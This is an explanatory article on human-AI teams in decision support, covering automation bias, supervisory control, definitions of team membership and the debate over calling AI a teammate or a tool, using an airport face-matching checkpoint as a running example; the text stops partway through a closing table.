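# Human-AI teams in high-stakes decision support: what makes them teams and not people using tools

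## Decision support, supervision and teams

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system that work interdependently toward a common goal. The term comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. Researchers in the field use it most often for work in which a wrong decision can kill someone, such as air defence, aviation and medicine, but they disagree about when it applies. Much of the software in these settings gives recommendations to a person, who may simply be using it as a tool, as a nurse uses a thermometer. Some researchers list conditions that an AI system must meet to count as a team member. Others think the word "team" misleads designers and users. In papers published in 2023, a group at Arizona State University treated being a team as a matter of degree, which it called "teamness". The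 dispute draws on older ideas about decision support, supervision and human teams.

### What decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that gathers information, recommends a decision or carries one out for a person or group. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* traces the term to a 1971 article by the management researchers Gorry and Scott Morton, who wanted a name for systems that help with decisions no routine can settle. Scott Morton had tested such a system in 1966 with marketing and production managers, who used it to plan the production of laundry equipment. He and Peter Keen published a textbook on the subject in 1978. According to Averweg's *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, they confined the term to decisions where computers can help but "the manager's judgment is essential".

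In *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) describe how decision support systems have steadily taken over more work from people. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the systems mostly collated and presented information. Military planners used them to assign housing and plan how many officers they would need. In the 2000s, designers turned to systems that recommended decisions. Machine learning has since produced systems that process far more complex information and can carry out decisions on their own.

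The dates are approximate. Power describes MYCIN, a rule-based program that helped physicians diagnose blood diseases, as growing out of Stanford research begun in 1965. Steven Alter's 1980 study of 56 decision support systems already included a category for programs that computed a specific suggested decision. The newer kinds also did not replace the older ones. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats the level of automation as a choice designers face each time, ranging from software that only presents the relevant data to software that leaves the operator out of the decision entirely. According to Cummings, full automation often works best for rigid tasks with little chance of failure, but high levels of automation are inadvisable where conditions keep changing, because no algorithm can account for everything that might matter.

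### The officer as supervisor

At some airport checkpoints, a face-matching system helps a security officer decide whether a traveller is the person in the passport. A camera photographs the traveller, and software computes how closely the picture resembles the passport photo. A screen shows "match" if the resemblance passes a set threshold and "mismatch" if it does not. The officer then approves or vetoes the result.

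Cohen and colleagues use this checkpoint as their example of supervisory control, in which a machine acts or recommends and a person monitors it and can approve or veto. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for the US Air Force, repeats a 1976 formulation by Sheridan and Johannsen, in which the person sets the overall goals, watches whether "operations are normal and proceeding as desired", and steps in when they are not.

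Supervising automation requires steady attention to something that rarely goes wrong, and people are bad at that. The National Academies committee notes that when automation works well, people get bored or turn to other things, and are then slow to notice and understand a fault. Researchers call this lapse complacency. An officer who has seen four hundred correct results in a morning will probably check the next one less carefully.

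Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. An officer with automation bias compares the two faces, sees that the ears are different, and approves anyway because the screen shows "match", whereas a complacent officer never really compares them. Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice, since Cummings also counts a failure to look for contrary evidence as automation bias.

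In the best-known laboratory experiment, run by Skitka and colleagues in 1999 and recounted by Cummings, subjects watched simple gauges while carrying out a tracking task, and an automated aid sometimes gave them wrong directives. Of 40 subjects, 39 followed wrong directives, although other indications contradicted the aid and they could have checked. Watching gauges in a laboratory is very different from passport control, but training may not prevent such automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University policy centre, reports that badly designed interfaces contribute to the bias even in pilots. Accountability seems to help more. In a flight simulation in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer of these errors.

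The standard example of automation bias outside the laboratory is the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three aircrew. (Cummings misdates this to 2004, as do Cohen and colleagues.) Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which is good evidence that a right of veto can give operators very little control. Cummings also blames confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training, so the case is poor evidence for automation bias in particular.

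A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the National Academies committee concluded that people "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators" of AI recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that the face-matching system is wrong about ten travellers in every thousand, and that an officer working alone would misjudge one pair of faces in ten. If the officer's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the officer would miss only one of the system's ten errors. If seeing the system's result led the officer to accept six of the ten, and the officer also rejected one in a hundred of its correct results, those rejections would add about ten new errors. The checkpoint would then make about sixteen errors per thousand travellers, compared with ten without the officer.

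Cohen and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They note that face-matching software already surpasses human accuracy in many circumstances, though the work they cite dates from 2006 and 2012. They still see reasons to keep the officer. Many laws and ethical codes require a person to have final authority over consequential decisions, and some emergencies call for a solution that no algorithm includes. When geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the pilots relied as little as they could on the cockpit's decision support and landed by hand on the Hudson River, saving all 155 people aboard.

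The legal reason for keeping a person involved is weaker than it looks, because a rule can require human oversight without defining what the overseer should do. The draft of the European Union's AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems, but critics complained that it left unclear how the overseer was supposed to make decisions safer or fairer. Researchers who speak of teams are trying, among other things, to define that role.

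### Groups and teams

The classical definition of a team, from Eduardo Salas and colleagues in 1992, is a group whose members are inherently interdependent in carrying out a common goal. In 1995, Salas, Bowers and Cannon-Bowers reviewed the research on teams and listed the elements of a team as two or more individuals, common goals, assigned roles and interdependence.

Teams differ from groups mainly in their interdependence, meaning that what one member does, or can do well, depends on what another does. The National Academies committee gives the example of several people who each bring information to a superior officer and each receive their own orders. They may all want the same outcome, and each may have a distinct job, but they are only a group. Four officers who work separate lanes at the airport are similar. If one goes home sick, the queue gets longer, but the other three carry on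 as before. A surgeon and an anaesthetist are a team because neither can safely take the next step without considering what the other is doing.

The definition also excludes tools. The committee observes that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but that these are not team members because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. Relying on something is therefore not enough to make it a teammate, because the dependence may be one-way, as it is when a soldier uses a map to choose a route.

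Team researchers also separate taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is doing one's own part of the job, which means knowing the equipment and procedures and carrying the procedures out. Teamwork is coordinating those parts, keeping teammates informed and backing them up. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) note in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that one person can do taskwork, but teamwork by definition takes more than one. An officer does taskwork when comparing a face with a photograph, and teamwork when warning the colleague taking over the lane that low sun has been spoiling the camera's pictures since four o'clock.

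Being good at taskwork, such as matching faces accurately, does not make a person or an AI system good at teamwork, or vice versa. An excellent diagnostician can be bad at working with others on a ward round. In studies of human teams that Lyons and colleagues review, teams whose members offered information without being asked generally performed better than teams whose members did not. This is a correlation, and teams that are already keeping up with their work have more time to offer information. But it explains why researchers who think of AI systems as team members care about more than the accuracy of the output.

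### Automation and autonomy

For most of its history the field studied automation, which the National Academies committee defines as technology that performs tasks independently, without continuous input from an operator. The committee calls a system autonomous if it can also respond to situations that its designers did not program or anticipate, and has some power to direct its own behaviour. Lyons and colleagues add that automation may have a good deal of latitude within a task, but its designer or operator has decided beforehand the contexts and conditions in which it runs.

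They illustrate the difference with a pilot. The pilot trusts the autopilot with his life and thinks of it as part of the controls, setting a heading much as he would press the button for a floor in a lift. He would likely recoil, though, if his commanders replaced his human wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. His safety depends on both machines, but he can easily verify what the autopilot does, while he would have to take it on faith that the drone will help him when he needs it.

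The distinction between automation and autonomy is less firm than this suggests. Lyons and colleagues hold that machines are deterministic, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They also commend a definition of autonomy as technology capable of working with people as teammates. Anyone who adopts that definition assumes that autonomous systems can be team members, which is the point in dispute. The checkpoint shows another complication. Its software may have learned to recognise faces from millions of examples, and in that sense it is advanced AI. But its role is pure automation, because someone else decided when it runs, what it compares and which two words it can display.

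### The turn to teaming and its sponsors

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the debate over whether computers are tools or teammates to two computing pioneers. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider compared working with a computer to thinking with a colleague, and in 1962, Douglas Engelbart described computers as aids that extend a person's own abilities. For decades, computers were too limited for the difference to matter much in practice. As they improved, human factors researchers began to move from "human-automation interaction", where they usually studied how a person monitors a machine, to "human-autonomy teaming", where they studied how the two coordinate.

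Much of the money and motive for human-AI teams came from the US military. The Department of Defense made automation and autonomy central to its third offset strategy, a plan to restore American technological dominance. In the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre quotes Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, who expected "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" to turn advances in AI into a decisive advantage. Lyons and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, list the advantages of such teams. Machines can process data faster and more broadly than people, and in theory a force that teams with them needs fewer soldiers for the same mission. The teams also suit missions whose details planners cannot specify in advance.

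The Air Force Research Laboratory then asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to examine the state of the research. The laboratory was concerned with command and control across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace at once, where there is more information than human staffs can handle. A committee of eleven, chaired by Mica Endsley, began a nine-month fast-track study in May 2021 and held a public workshop that July. Its members included Cummings, as well as Nancy Cooke and Erin Chiou of Arizona State University, who both later co-authored Cohen's paper on teamness. The committee's 2022 report set out 57 research objectives for the following fifteen years.

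The National Academies committee based its central argument on thirty years of research showing that people struggle to monitor complex automation, a problem it said more capable AI would not cure. It therefore recommended designing people and AI systems as teams, with the human generally in authority for ethical and practical reasons. The finding about monitoring is well supported, but the recommendation is less certain, because evidence that people are poor monitors does not establish that they will be better team members. The committee itself described the superior performance of human-AI teams as an assumption that would hold only under certain conditions. The terms of the commission also favoured teams from the start, since the sponsor had asked for design considerations for "warfighter systems that incorporate human-AI teaming". The committee did consider the case against human-AI teams,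 and rejected it.

The checkpoint does not fully meet the classical definition of a team. The officer and the face-matching system have distinct roles and arguably serve a common goal, but the dependence is one-way. The officer's decision depends on the system's result, while the system will compute the same result for the next traveller whether the officer approved or vetoed the last one. It cannot warn the officer that the light is bad, and the officer cannot tell it that the traveller has just had jaw surgery. To make the two a team, would we have to change the software's abilities, the way it and the officer pass work back and forth, or only the way the officer thinks about it?

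## Conditions for counting an AI system as a team member

Researchers have mostly tried to distinguish AI team members from AI tools by listing conditions. Nearly every list includes interdependence and a common goal, but some lists are much stricter than others. The face-matching software at the checkpoint meets more of the conditions than one might expect.

### Goal, role and agency

O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* sets out a widely cited definition from a review that he and three colleagues published in 2020. They were reviewing experiments on "human-autonomy teams", their term for human-AI teams, and used the definition to exclude experiments in which a person merely operated automation. It requires people and AI systems to depend on each other in both their work and its outcomes, and to pursue a common goal together. Each must have a distinct role, and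 the people involved must see each as a team member. The AI system must also have some agency, meaning that it acts partly on its own initiative. They found 76 studies that met these conditions.

The common goal is hard to test. The officer wants to stop people from travelling on someone else's passport. If sharing that goal only means contributing to the same result, the software shares it, but so does the barrier that keeps people from walking past. If it means keeping track of the goal and changing course when an action fails to serve it, the software does not share it, since it compares blurred photographs the same way it compares sharp ones. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, criticise the usual definitions for leaving this open, along with whether the goal belongs to the task or to the team. Lyons and colleagues narrow the problem a little. They think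 a human-AI team should have to consider only goals close to its own task, within aims that its organisation has already set, so the software would not need to consider border policy.

The software has a distinct role, since it compares the pictures and the officer decides. Some officers may see it as a team member and others may not. O'Neill's review could not strictly require that people see the AI system as a team member, because some of the studies did not report this. O'Neill thinks the participants in those studies probably did.

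The review judged agency on a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time, as the Patriot did, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The review counted levels 5 and 6 as partial agency and anything above them as high agency. The checkpoint software can display only two words, but it is at about level 5 and so has partial agency. The scale measures who makes the final decision before an action, which is a poor guide to initiative. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, that the scale cannot capture complex interactions between people and machines. Researchers have also not settled how much agency is enough. O'Neill requires some. McNeese,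 who co-wrote the review, gives the same criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* but requires a "significant degree".

Greater agency can also reduce interdependence. If the airport let the software open the gate without the officer, the software would move to the top of the scale, but there would be no team. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, describes a similar shift in robotics, where researchers now ask both how autonomous a robot should be and which functions it should have and which the person should keep.

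### Conditions borrowed from human teams

Berretta and colleagues, mostly work psychologists, mapped the citations among papers published from 2021 onward and read the best-connected ones. The papers used "interaction", "cooperation" and "collaboration" more or less interchangeably, and the only elaborate definition was O'Neill's. Berretta and colleagues thought it focused on the technology and neglected the mutual support within a team, so they wrote a longer one.

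Their definition keeps interdependence and the common goal, and adds that people and AI must have unique and complementary capabilities. Roles must adapt as the work goes on. Members must coordinate and communicate in both directions, and let each other know what they intend. They also need trust within the team, shared mental models (similar enough pictures of the task and of each other to predict what will happen) and shared situation awareness (the same understanding of the parts of the current situation that concern them all).

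The checkpoint meets almost none of these conditions. Its roles never change, though in a more adaptable arrangement the software might clear the easy matches when the queue is long and pass only the doubtful faces to the officer. Communication is a single word in one direction. The officer may know that the camera works poorly in low sun, but the software has no information about the sun or the officer. Trust is also one-sided, because only the officer can trust the other too much or too little.

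Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, treat adapting roles as complementary to O'Neill's distinct roles. In their account, each member has a defined job that can change when circumstances do. For example, a nurse on a ward team who normally gives the drugs may take over chest compressions.

A more serious difficulty is that several of the added conditions describe a good team rather than any team. If a captain and first officer distrust each other and disagree about where the aircraft is, they are a dangerous crew but still a crew. Berretta and colleagues took many of their ingredients from papers on what makes human-AI teams succeed, and they acknowledge that these papers variously used success to mean forming a team, performing well as one and feeling like one. The National Academies committee had listed appropriate trust, and the ability to anticipate what the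 AI system will do, as conditions for a human-AI team to perform well, which seems a better place for them than the definition of a team. If the definition includes trust, researchers cannot test whether human-AI teams with more trust do better than those with less, because the definition excludes teams without it.

Conditions borrowed from human teams may also set the wrong standard for AI. McNeese argues that an AI teammate need not and should not interact as a person would, and that this does not make it a tool. He is surely right that a machine could keep its teammates informed without conversing like a colleague. But his argument does not establish which conditions matter for the work and which are only habits of human teams.

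### What a "team player" has to do

An older list avoids some of these problems because it concerns what coordination requires. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people do when they coordinate over an extended series of actions. They enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns. They must be able to predict and direct one another and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they all rely on to understand each other's messages.

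The compact requires less agreement about goals than O'Neill's and Berretta's definitions do. Drivers on a motorway each want only their own safe journey, but they have a compact about the rules of the road. The compact does require anyone who drops out to signal it, as a driver rushing someone to hospital does by turning on the hazard lights. At the checkpoint, the software may show "mismatch" both for a photograph ruined by glare and for a photograph of an impostor. In the first case the software has in effect stopped doing its job, and the officer gets no sign of it.

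From these requirements Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for designers. An AI system that is to be a team player must:

1. fulfil the compact, including giving notice when it can no longer do its part;
2. model what the other participants intend and how they are getting on;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret the signals others give about theirs;
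7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan collaboratively, treating plans as open to revision;
9. help direct attention to what matters;
10. keep down the time and effort that coordination costs everyone.

The ninth condition is harder to meet than it sounds. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the pilots have to take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues note that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late, because the right moment depends on what else is going on. A good first officer would mention the ice when the captain had a moment to listen.

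Some of the challenges also conflict with each other. The more a system adapts to its operator, the less predictable it may become, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to it.

The checkpoint software accepts very little direction. It does reasonably well on predictability and coordination effort, since the same two photographs always give the same result and its one-word output takes no time to read. It fails the other items. In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no current or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the compact. Parts of the list now look much more achievable, since Lou and colleagues describe AI agents that plan in several steps, explain their output and keep up long exchanges with users. Whether any machine can enter into an agreement remains disputed. But Klein and colleagues expected that some agents might one day be team members in the way that a young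 child or a novice can be. Since a novice is usually part of the team, even they did not treat the list as a set of requirements for membership.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Every definition includes interdependence. The organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of it in 1967, and later team researchers added a fourth.

In pooled interdependence, members contribute to a joint result without interacting. The four officers on separate lanes are an example, because the number of travellers the airport handles in a morning is the sum of the numbers each officer handles. In sequential interdependence, one member must act before another can. The checkpoint works this way, as do many systems that make a recommendation to a person, who then decides.

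Reciprocal interdependence is a back-and-forth between two members. Hughes and Habli cite an experiment with the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and an AI system had access to different cooking steps and had to supply each other to complete an order. The checkpoint would become reciprocal if the officer could ask for a second photograph, without glasses, get a new result, and ask again about the part of the face that still did not match.

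In intensive interdependence, all the members work together as a unit. In another experiment, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer flew simulated reconnaissance missions. The navigator supplied the route, but the pilot had to fly it so that the photographer could take a usable picture, and it made no sense to move on until the photographer had one.

Neither O'Neill's definition nor Berretta's specifies which kind of interdependence makes a team. Pooled interdependence seems too weak, since by the classical definition the four officers are only a group. If sequential interdependence is enough, the checkpoint qualifies, but then it is hard to exclude a pocket calculator, which must also produce its answer before anyone can use it. Hughes and Habli similarly observe that a sufficiently generous reading would find interdependence in a calculator or an automatic light. Requiring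 at least reciprocal interdependence would fit the idea of mutual dependence much better, and would exclude much decision support.

### Required and optional dependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, thought that Thompson's kinds of interdependence missed much of what happens when people and machines work closely on one task. They define capacity as everything an entity needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills and resources. An entity that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity.

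Some dependencies are required, or "hard". An engine and a goods wagon, for example, need each other to move goods. Other dependencies are optional, or "soft", because each party could manage alone but they could do better together. Johnson and colleagues give everyday examples, such as telling someone that you are running late, that they should watch their step or that it has started to rain. In their experience, how a team handles optional dependencies often separates great teams from good ones. They offer no measurements for this, but it agrees with the finding that human teams whose members volunteer information tend to perform better.

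A relationship that resolves one dependency may create another. A guide dog helps a blind person avoid obstacles, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. Likewise, the checkpoint software helps the officer compare faces, but the officer now needs to know when the camera is failing.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into three design requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already called observability and directability fundamental, but did not list predictability separately. Observability means each party can see what matters about the other's status and about its knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning its own. Directability means each can influence what the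 other does, by a command or by something as slight as a warning. Most of the ten challenges fit under these headings. For example, revealing one's status and interpreting signals belong to observability, and negotiating goals is a form of mutual directability.

All three properties apply in both directions, and the checkpoint does worst on this requirement. The officer sees a one-word result but not how close the resemblance was to the threshold, and can overrule the software but not make it take another picture. The other direction is almost entirely missing, because the software receives no information about what the officer has noticed. Johnson and colleagues aim only for enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen, and they warn that too much information can be as bad as too little.

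To choose which relationships to support, designers break a task into steps, list the capacities each step needs, and rate who could perform it and who could help. At the checkpoint, the camera usually takes a usable photograph, but an officer who noticed the glare could improve it by moving the traveller half a metre. The officer and the system can both compare faces, and both make mistakes. Only the officer can ask whether the traveller has had surgery. This analysis would identify several useful relationships, but the present design supports only one.

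Comparing faces is also an optional dependence, because the officer can do it unaided. An AI system can therefore be interdependent with a person without being indispensable. Johnson and colleagues' method helps a designer find out what would make the officer and the software work together better, but it does not set a threshold for how many interdependence relationships make a team.

### What researchers have studied as human-AI teams

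Hughes and Habli, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, examined how experimenters had used the term "human-AI team". They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 with the term or a variant in the title or keywords. They excluded 111 papers because these used the term only for the performance of some combination of people and AI and did not describe the set-up further. The final set contained 53 papers reporting 54 experimental studies. Hughes then coded each study using categories that Wildman and colleagues developed for human teams in 2012.

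The clusters are based on four of these categories: the kind of interdependence, whether members could exchange roles, who led, and how communication flowed. Five combinations each occurred in at least three studies, and together they cover 42 of the 54.

| Cluster | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI system | Sequential | Different | One member | 18 |
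| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI system | Reciprocal | Different | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI system | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

Team members communicated up and down a hierarchy when one member led, and freely when they shared leadership. No study had pooled interdependence. Human-AI teams were typically pairs, with one person and one AI system in 34 of the papers, and no study combined several people with several AI systems. Games were the most common application.

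The largest cluster includes an experiment similar to the checkpoint. Smith and colleagues had participants compare a face with a record, receive the AI system's recommendation and decide whether to let the person into a restricted building. In another experiment, which Hughes and Habli coded as intensive, with shared leadership, two people and an AI system looked for suspicious luggage in airport X-ray images. Both experiments involve security checks by "human-AI teams", but a finding about sharing leadership in the second would be of little use in the first, where only one member can lead.

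Under a strict reading of Berretta's definition, Hughes and Habli would exclude 25 of the studies, or 46 percent. These are the 18 AI Assistant studies, because the AI system seems to be only a tool, and the seven studies with interchangeable roles, because the AI system has no unique capability. The figure is, if anything, too low, because their own coding shows interchangeable roles in five more studies outside the main clusters. Excluding those under the same rule would raise the total to 30.

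The case for excluding the AI Assistant studies is much stronger than the case for excluding those with interchangeable roles. In the AI Assistant studies, the person could do the whole task alone and always made the final decision. Neither fact rules out a team, since optional help can still be teamwork and a surgeon also makes the final decisions, but the one-way sequence is a good reason for doubt. In four of the seven studies with interchangeable roles, a person and an AI system played as a pair, in some cases passing a ball back and forth in the game *Rocket League*. Two people doing that would clearly be a team, so the condition of unique capabilities should probably be dropped. The count of 25 therefore reflects an awkward definition as well as loose use of the term.

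The coding also has weaknesses. One person did it, and categories made for human teams did not always fit. Some papers did not state how long the team was meant to last, so Hughes and Habli imagined the task in real use and asked whether people would do it once or as part of a lasting arrangement. They therefore labelled 14 of the 18 AI Assistant studies "long term". In one of these, people sorted pictures of churches, golf balls and dog breeds with suggestions from an AI system, and the study counts as long term because people could do such sorting as a job. The label therefore does not show that anyone worked with the same AI system for more than one session.

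Hughes and Habli propose a checklist of twelve questions for authors to answer, so that future studies are easier to compare. Some questions cover the number of people and AI systems, the intended application, the goal, what each side does and how they interact. The rest follow the categories for human teams, from the kind of interdependence to the life span. For the checkpoint, the answers would describe a sequential pair with fixed roles and one leader. The checklist would be even more useful if it had separate questions for how long the team is supposed to last and how long the experimenters observed it.

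## Arguments against treating AI as a team member

Some researchers think better definitions would not help, because nobody should treat an AI system as a team member. They argue that machines lack the kind of mind that membership requires, that the word "teammate" leads designers to build worse systems, and that a machine cannot be held accountable for its part of the work. Only the argument about minds depends on what a team is, so someone could believe that an AI system meets every condition on O'Neill's list and still think that calling it a teammate is a bad idea.

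### Capacity

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots could not be teammates. Nass had helped to show that people often respond to computers much as they respond to other people, so he knew how tempting the idea was. With points that later writers added, the argument is:

1. Members of a team share an intention, have mental models of the task and of each other, and have a self with needs of its own.
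2. Machines have none of these.
3. Machines therefore cannot be members of a team.

Quandt (2023), in *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report*, defends part of the first premise. He objects that the committee described membership only by what members do, know and contribute. He argues that a person who sits at a station and follows instructions, unaware of any common goal or of anyone else working towards it, contributes but is not part of a team, and he seems to be right. In his view, a team member also needs a shared intent, real coordination with others and some autonomy.

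Quandt also requires mutual awareness. An AI team member must be aware of its own task, aware that its teammate is aware of theirs, aware that the teammate knows this, and so on without end. Members need this awareness to anticipate each other's actions, which they can do only if each assumes that the others are handling their tasks sensibly.

Taken literally, this requirement would disqualify people too, because nobody holds an endless series of thoughts about a colleague. A weaker requirement would be that each member expects the others to do their part and changes its own plans when they cannot. In Quandt's example, soldiers can secure a position only after pilots have destroyed a target. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups need new aims. An observer could check whether a machine adjusts in such a case without deciding whether it is aware of anything. Quandt wants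 a theory of acting together, and a mathematical model of it, as a first step towards integrating AI systems into teams. He does not conclude that they cannot be team members.

Defenders of treating AI as a team member often reply by pointing to search and rescue teams that pair people with dogs, as McCarthy (2023) notes in *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among human factors researchers. The handler decides where to search, the dog finds the scent, and the handler reads the dog's behaviour to decide where to go next. The dog probably doesn't know that it is saving a life. Cooke, replying to McCarthy, suggested treating machine teammates as "members of another species". Phillips and colleagues (2016) had already proposed human-animal teams as a model for human-robot teams.

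The dog example is a good answer to critics who think a team member must have a human mind, but a critic can accept dogs and still exclude software. A dog gets tired and frightened, wants to find what it is looking for, and watches its handler for cues, so it has at least a simple version of what the first premise requires. Many AI systems also fail the standard set by the comparison with dogs. A handler can call a dog back and send it round the other side of a building, but the officer at the checkpoint cannot get the face-matching software to run the comparison again.

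Some claims in the second premise are much more dated than others. The claim about mental models concerns the limits of particular systems. McCarthy reported it in 2023 as one of the critics' main grounds, but given what AI agents can now do, critics would have to test current systems rather than rely on what robots could do in 2007. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Kartik Talamadupula, an AI executive, called large language models "glorified sentence completers in some sense" and thought that people and robots were still far from teaming. If this is an objection, it too applies only to one generation of models.

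The claim about a self is different, because a system does not acquire needs of its own by becoming more accurate or planning further ahead. But it is unclear why a team member must have needs. They often get in the way in human teams, as when a surgeon has to put aside a strong wish to go home, and a machine without wishes avoids that problem. A better reason to require needs is that they give a member a stake in the outcome. A first officer who makes a mistake may die with the captain, and both know this, so the first officer has a reason to be careful that an autopilot lacks. This difference is real, but it seems to bear more on how far to rely on a system than on whether it is a team member.

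Some critics set the standard higher still. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, quotes Sarkar's test of whether AI is a collaborator, which requires it to behave "in all important respects as a human collaborator does". Whether the test is fair depends almost entirely on which respects are important. AI does not need to joke with colleagues at the end of a shift, but it is fair to require it to give notice when it can no longer do its job, a requirement close to the Basic Compact of Klein and colleagues.

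Criteria for team membership can also be too loose. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, accept that AI lacks human-like shared understanding but hold that it can still be a team member, because complementary strengths can define collaboration without mutual understanding. By itself, this criterion would also include simple tools. Christopher Miller, who sat on the National Academies committee, pointed out in McCarthy's discussion that even a lever is independent of him and has a different role in reaching a common goal, yet he does not tend to think of it as a teammate. Miller agrees that machines can be teammates, but thinks that whether to regard them that way depends on how complex and autonomous their behaviour is.

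### "Teammate" or "supertool"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the best-known argument about design, most fully in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*. He argues that metaphors influence what designers build, and that a designer who sets out to make a teammate will try to copy human abilities instead of using what computers are distinctively good at. The resulting system may talk fluently and seem to have intentions, but leave its users with less control over it and less sure who is responsible. Shneiderman therefore wants designers to speak of "supertools", very capable devices that remain under human control.

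The argument also relies on Shneiderman's idea that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a system can have a great deal of both. Tong describes this as Shneiderman's central theoretical contribution. A digital camera, for example, adjusts the exposure and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what the picture will look like. Designers have long assumed instead that more automation means less human control, as on the ten-level scale that O'Neill's review used.

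At the checkpoint, a supertool would still compare the faces by itself, but it would also show the officer how close the result was, mark the parts of the face that differed, and take another photograph on request. Johnson and colleagues' analysis would suggest almost the same design, although they set out to design for teamwork. For much decision support, a careful designer may therefore build a similar system whether they think of it as a tool or a teammate.

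The choice between "teammate" and "supertool" matters more when the software would have to take the initiative. Suppose an officer has approved forty travellers in a row after glancing at each for less than a second. A good colleague would point this out. A designer of supertools could add a warning, as car makers add a chime for an unfastened seat belt, but is less likely to think of it than a designer who pictures the software as a teammate. The teammate metaphor also suggests a name and a friendly voice, though, and these would not help the officer pay attention.

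The usual reply to Shneiderman is that a teammate need not be human-like or in charge. Cooke adds that designing a machine to work well as a teammate can make it more human-centred, and *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that an AI teammate should not take control from a person. Both points are reasonable but only partly answer him, because they concern what "teammate" ought to mean, while he is predicting what designers will do when they hear the word. Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, gave a better reply in McCarthy's discussion. He thinks the word "tool" is dangerous as well, because it hides how a machine that draws conclusions from data changes the thinking of the people around it. A designer who thinks of the face-matching software as a kind of magnifying glass may never ask whether seeing "match" first changes what the officer notices.

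Researchers could test Shneiderman's prediction by asking some designers for a teammate and others for a supertool, then comparing how well people decide with the results. The available evidence is mostly about users. *What's in a Name?* (June 2026) covers one survey and two experiments in which people read descriptions of AI at work. It reports that employees who saw their AI system as a teammate accepted it more readily. However, presenting AI as a teammate was linked to lower acceptance on some measures once the researchers had allowed for how much of a mind people thought the AI had. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist interviewed in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), suggests that employees may resist the "teammate" label because they feel the organisation is devaluing them.

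These findings give managers a reason to be careful with the word, but do not establish that using it leads to worse systems. Accepting a system more readily is not always an improvement either. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which trust rises but decisions do not improve.

The word "tool" also probably doesn't protect people from trusting a system too much. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Communications of the ACM that calling AI a partner is a mistake because it makes people think of it as human. His example was sentencing, where he thinks AI has had too much influence. But courts generally call such software a risk assessment tool, and the 39 subjects who followed wrong directives in Skitka's experiment were watching gauges. Etzioni has also seen doctors pay too little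 attention to AI, which suggests that neither label would be enough to correct how much people rely on it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that many of the warnings are based on confusing how people see an AI system with how the whole team performs.

The dispute has continued. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), which appeared online in June 2025 and in print a year later. Those who took part in McCarthy's discussion in 2023 already disagreed about more than the answer:

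| Researcher | Position |
|---|---|
| Nancy Cooke | Machines can be teammates, of a different kind from people |
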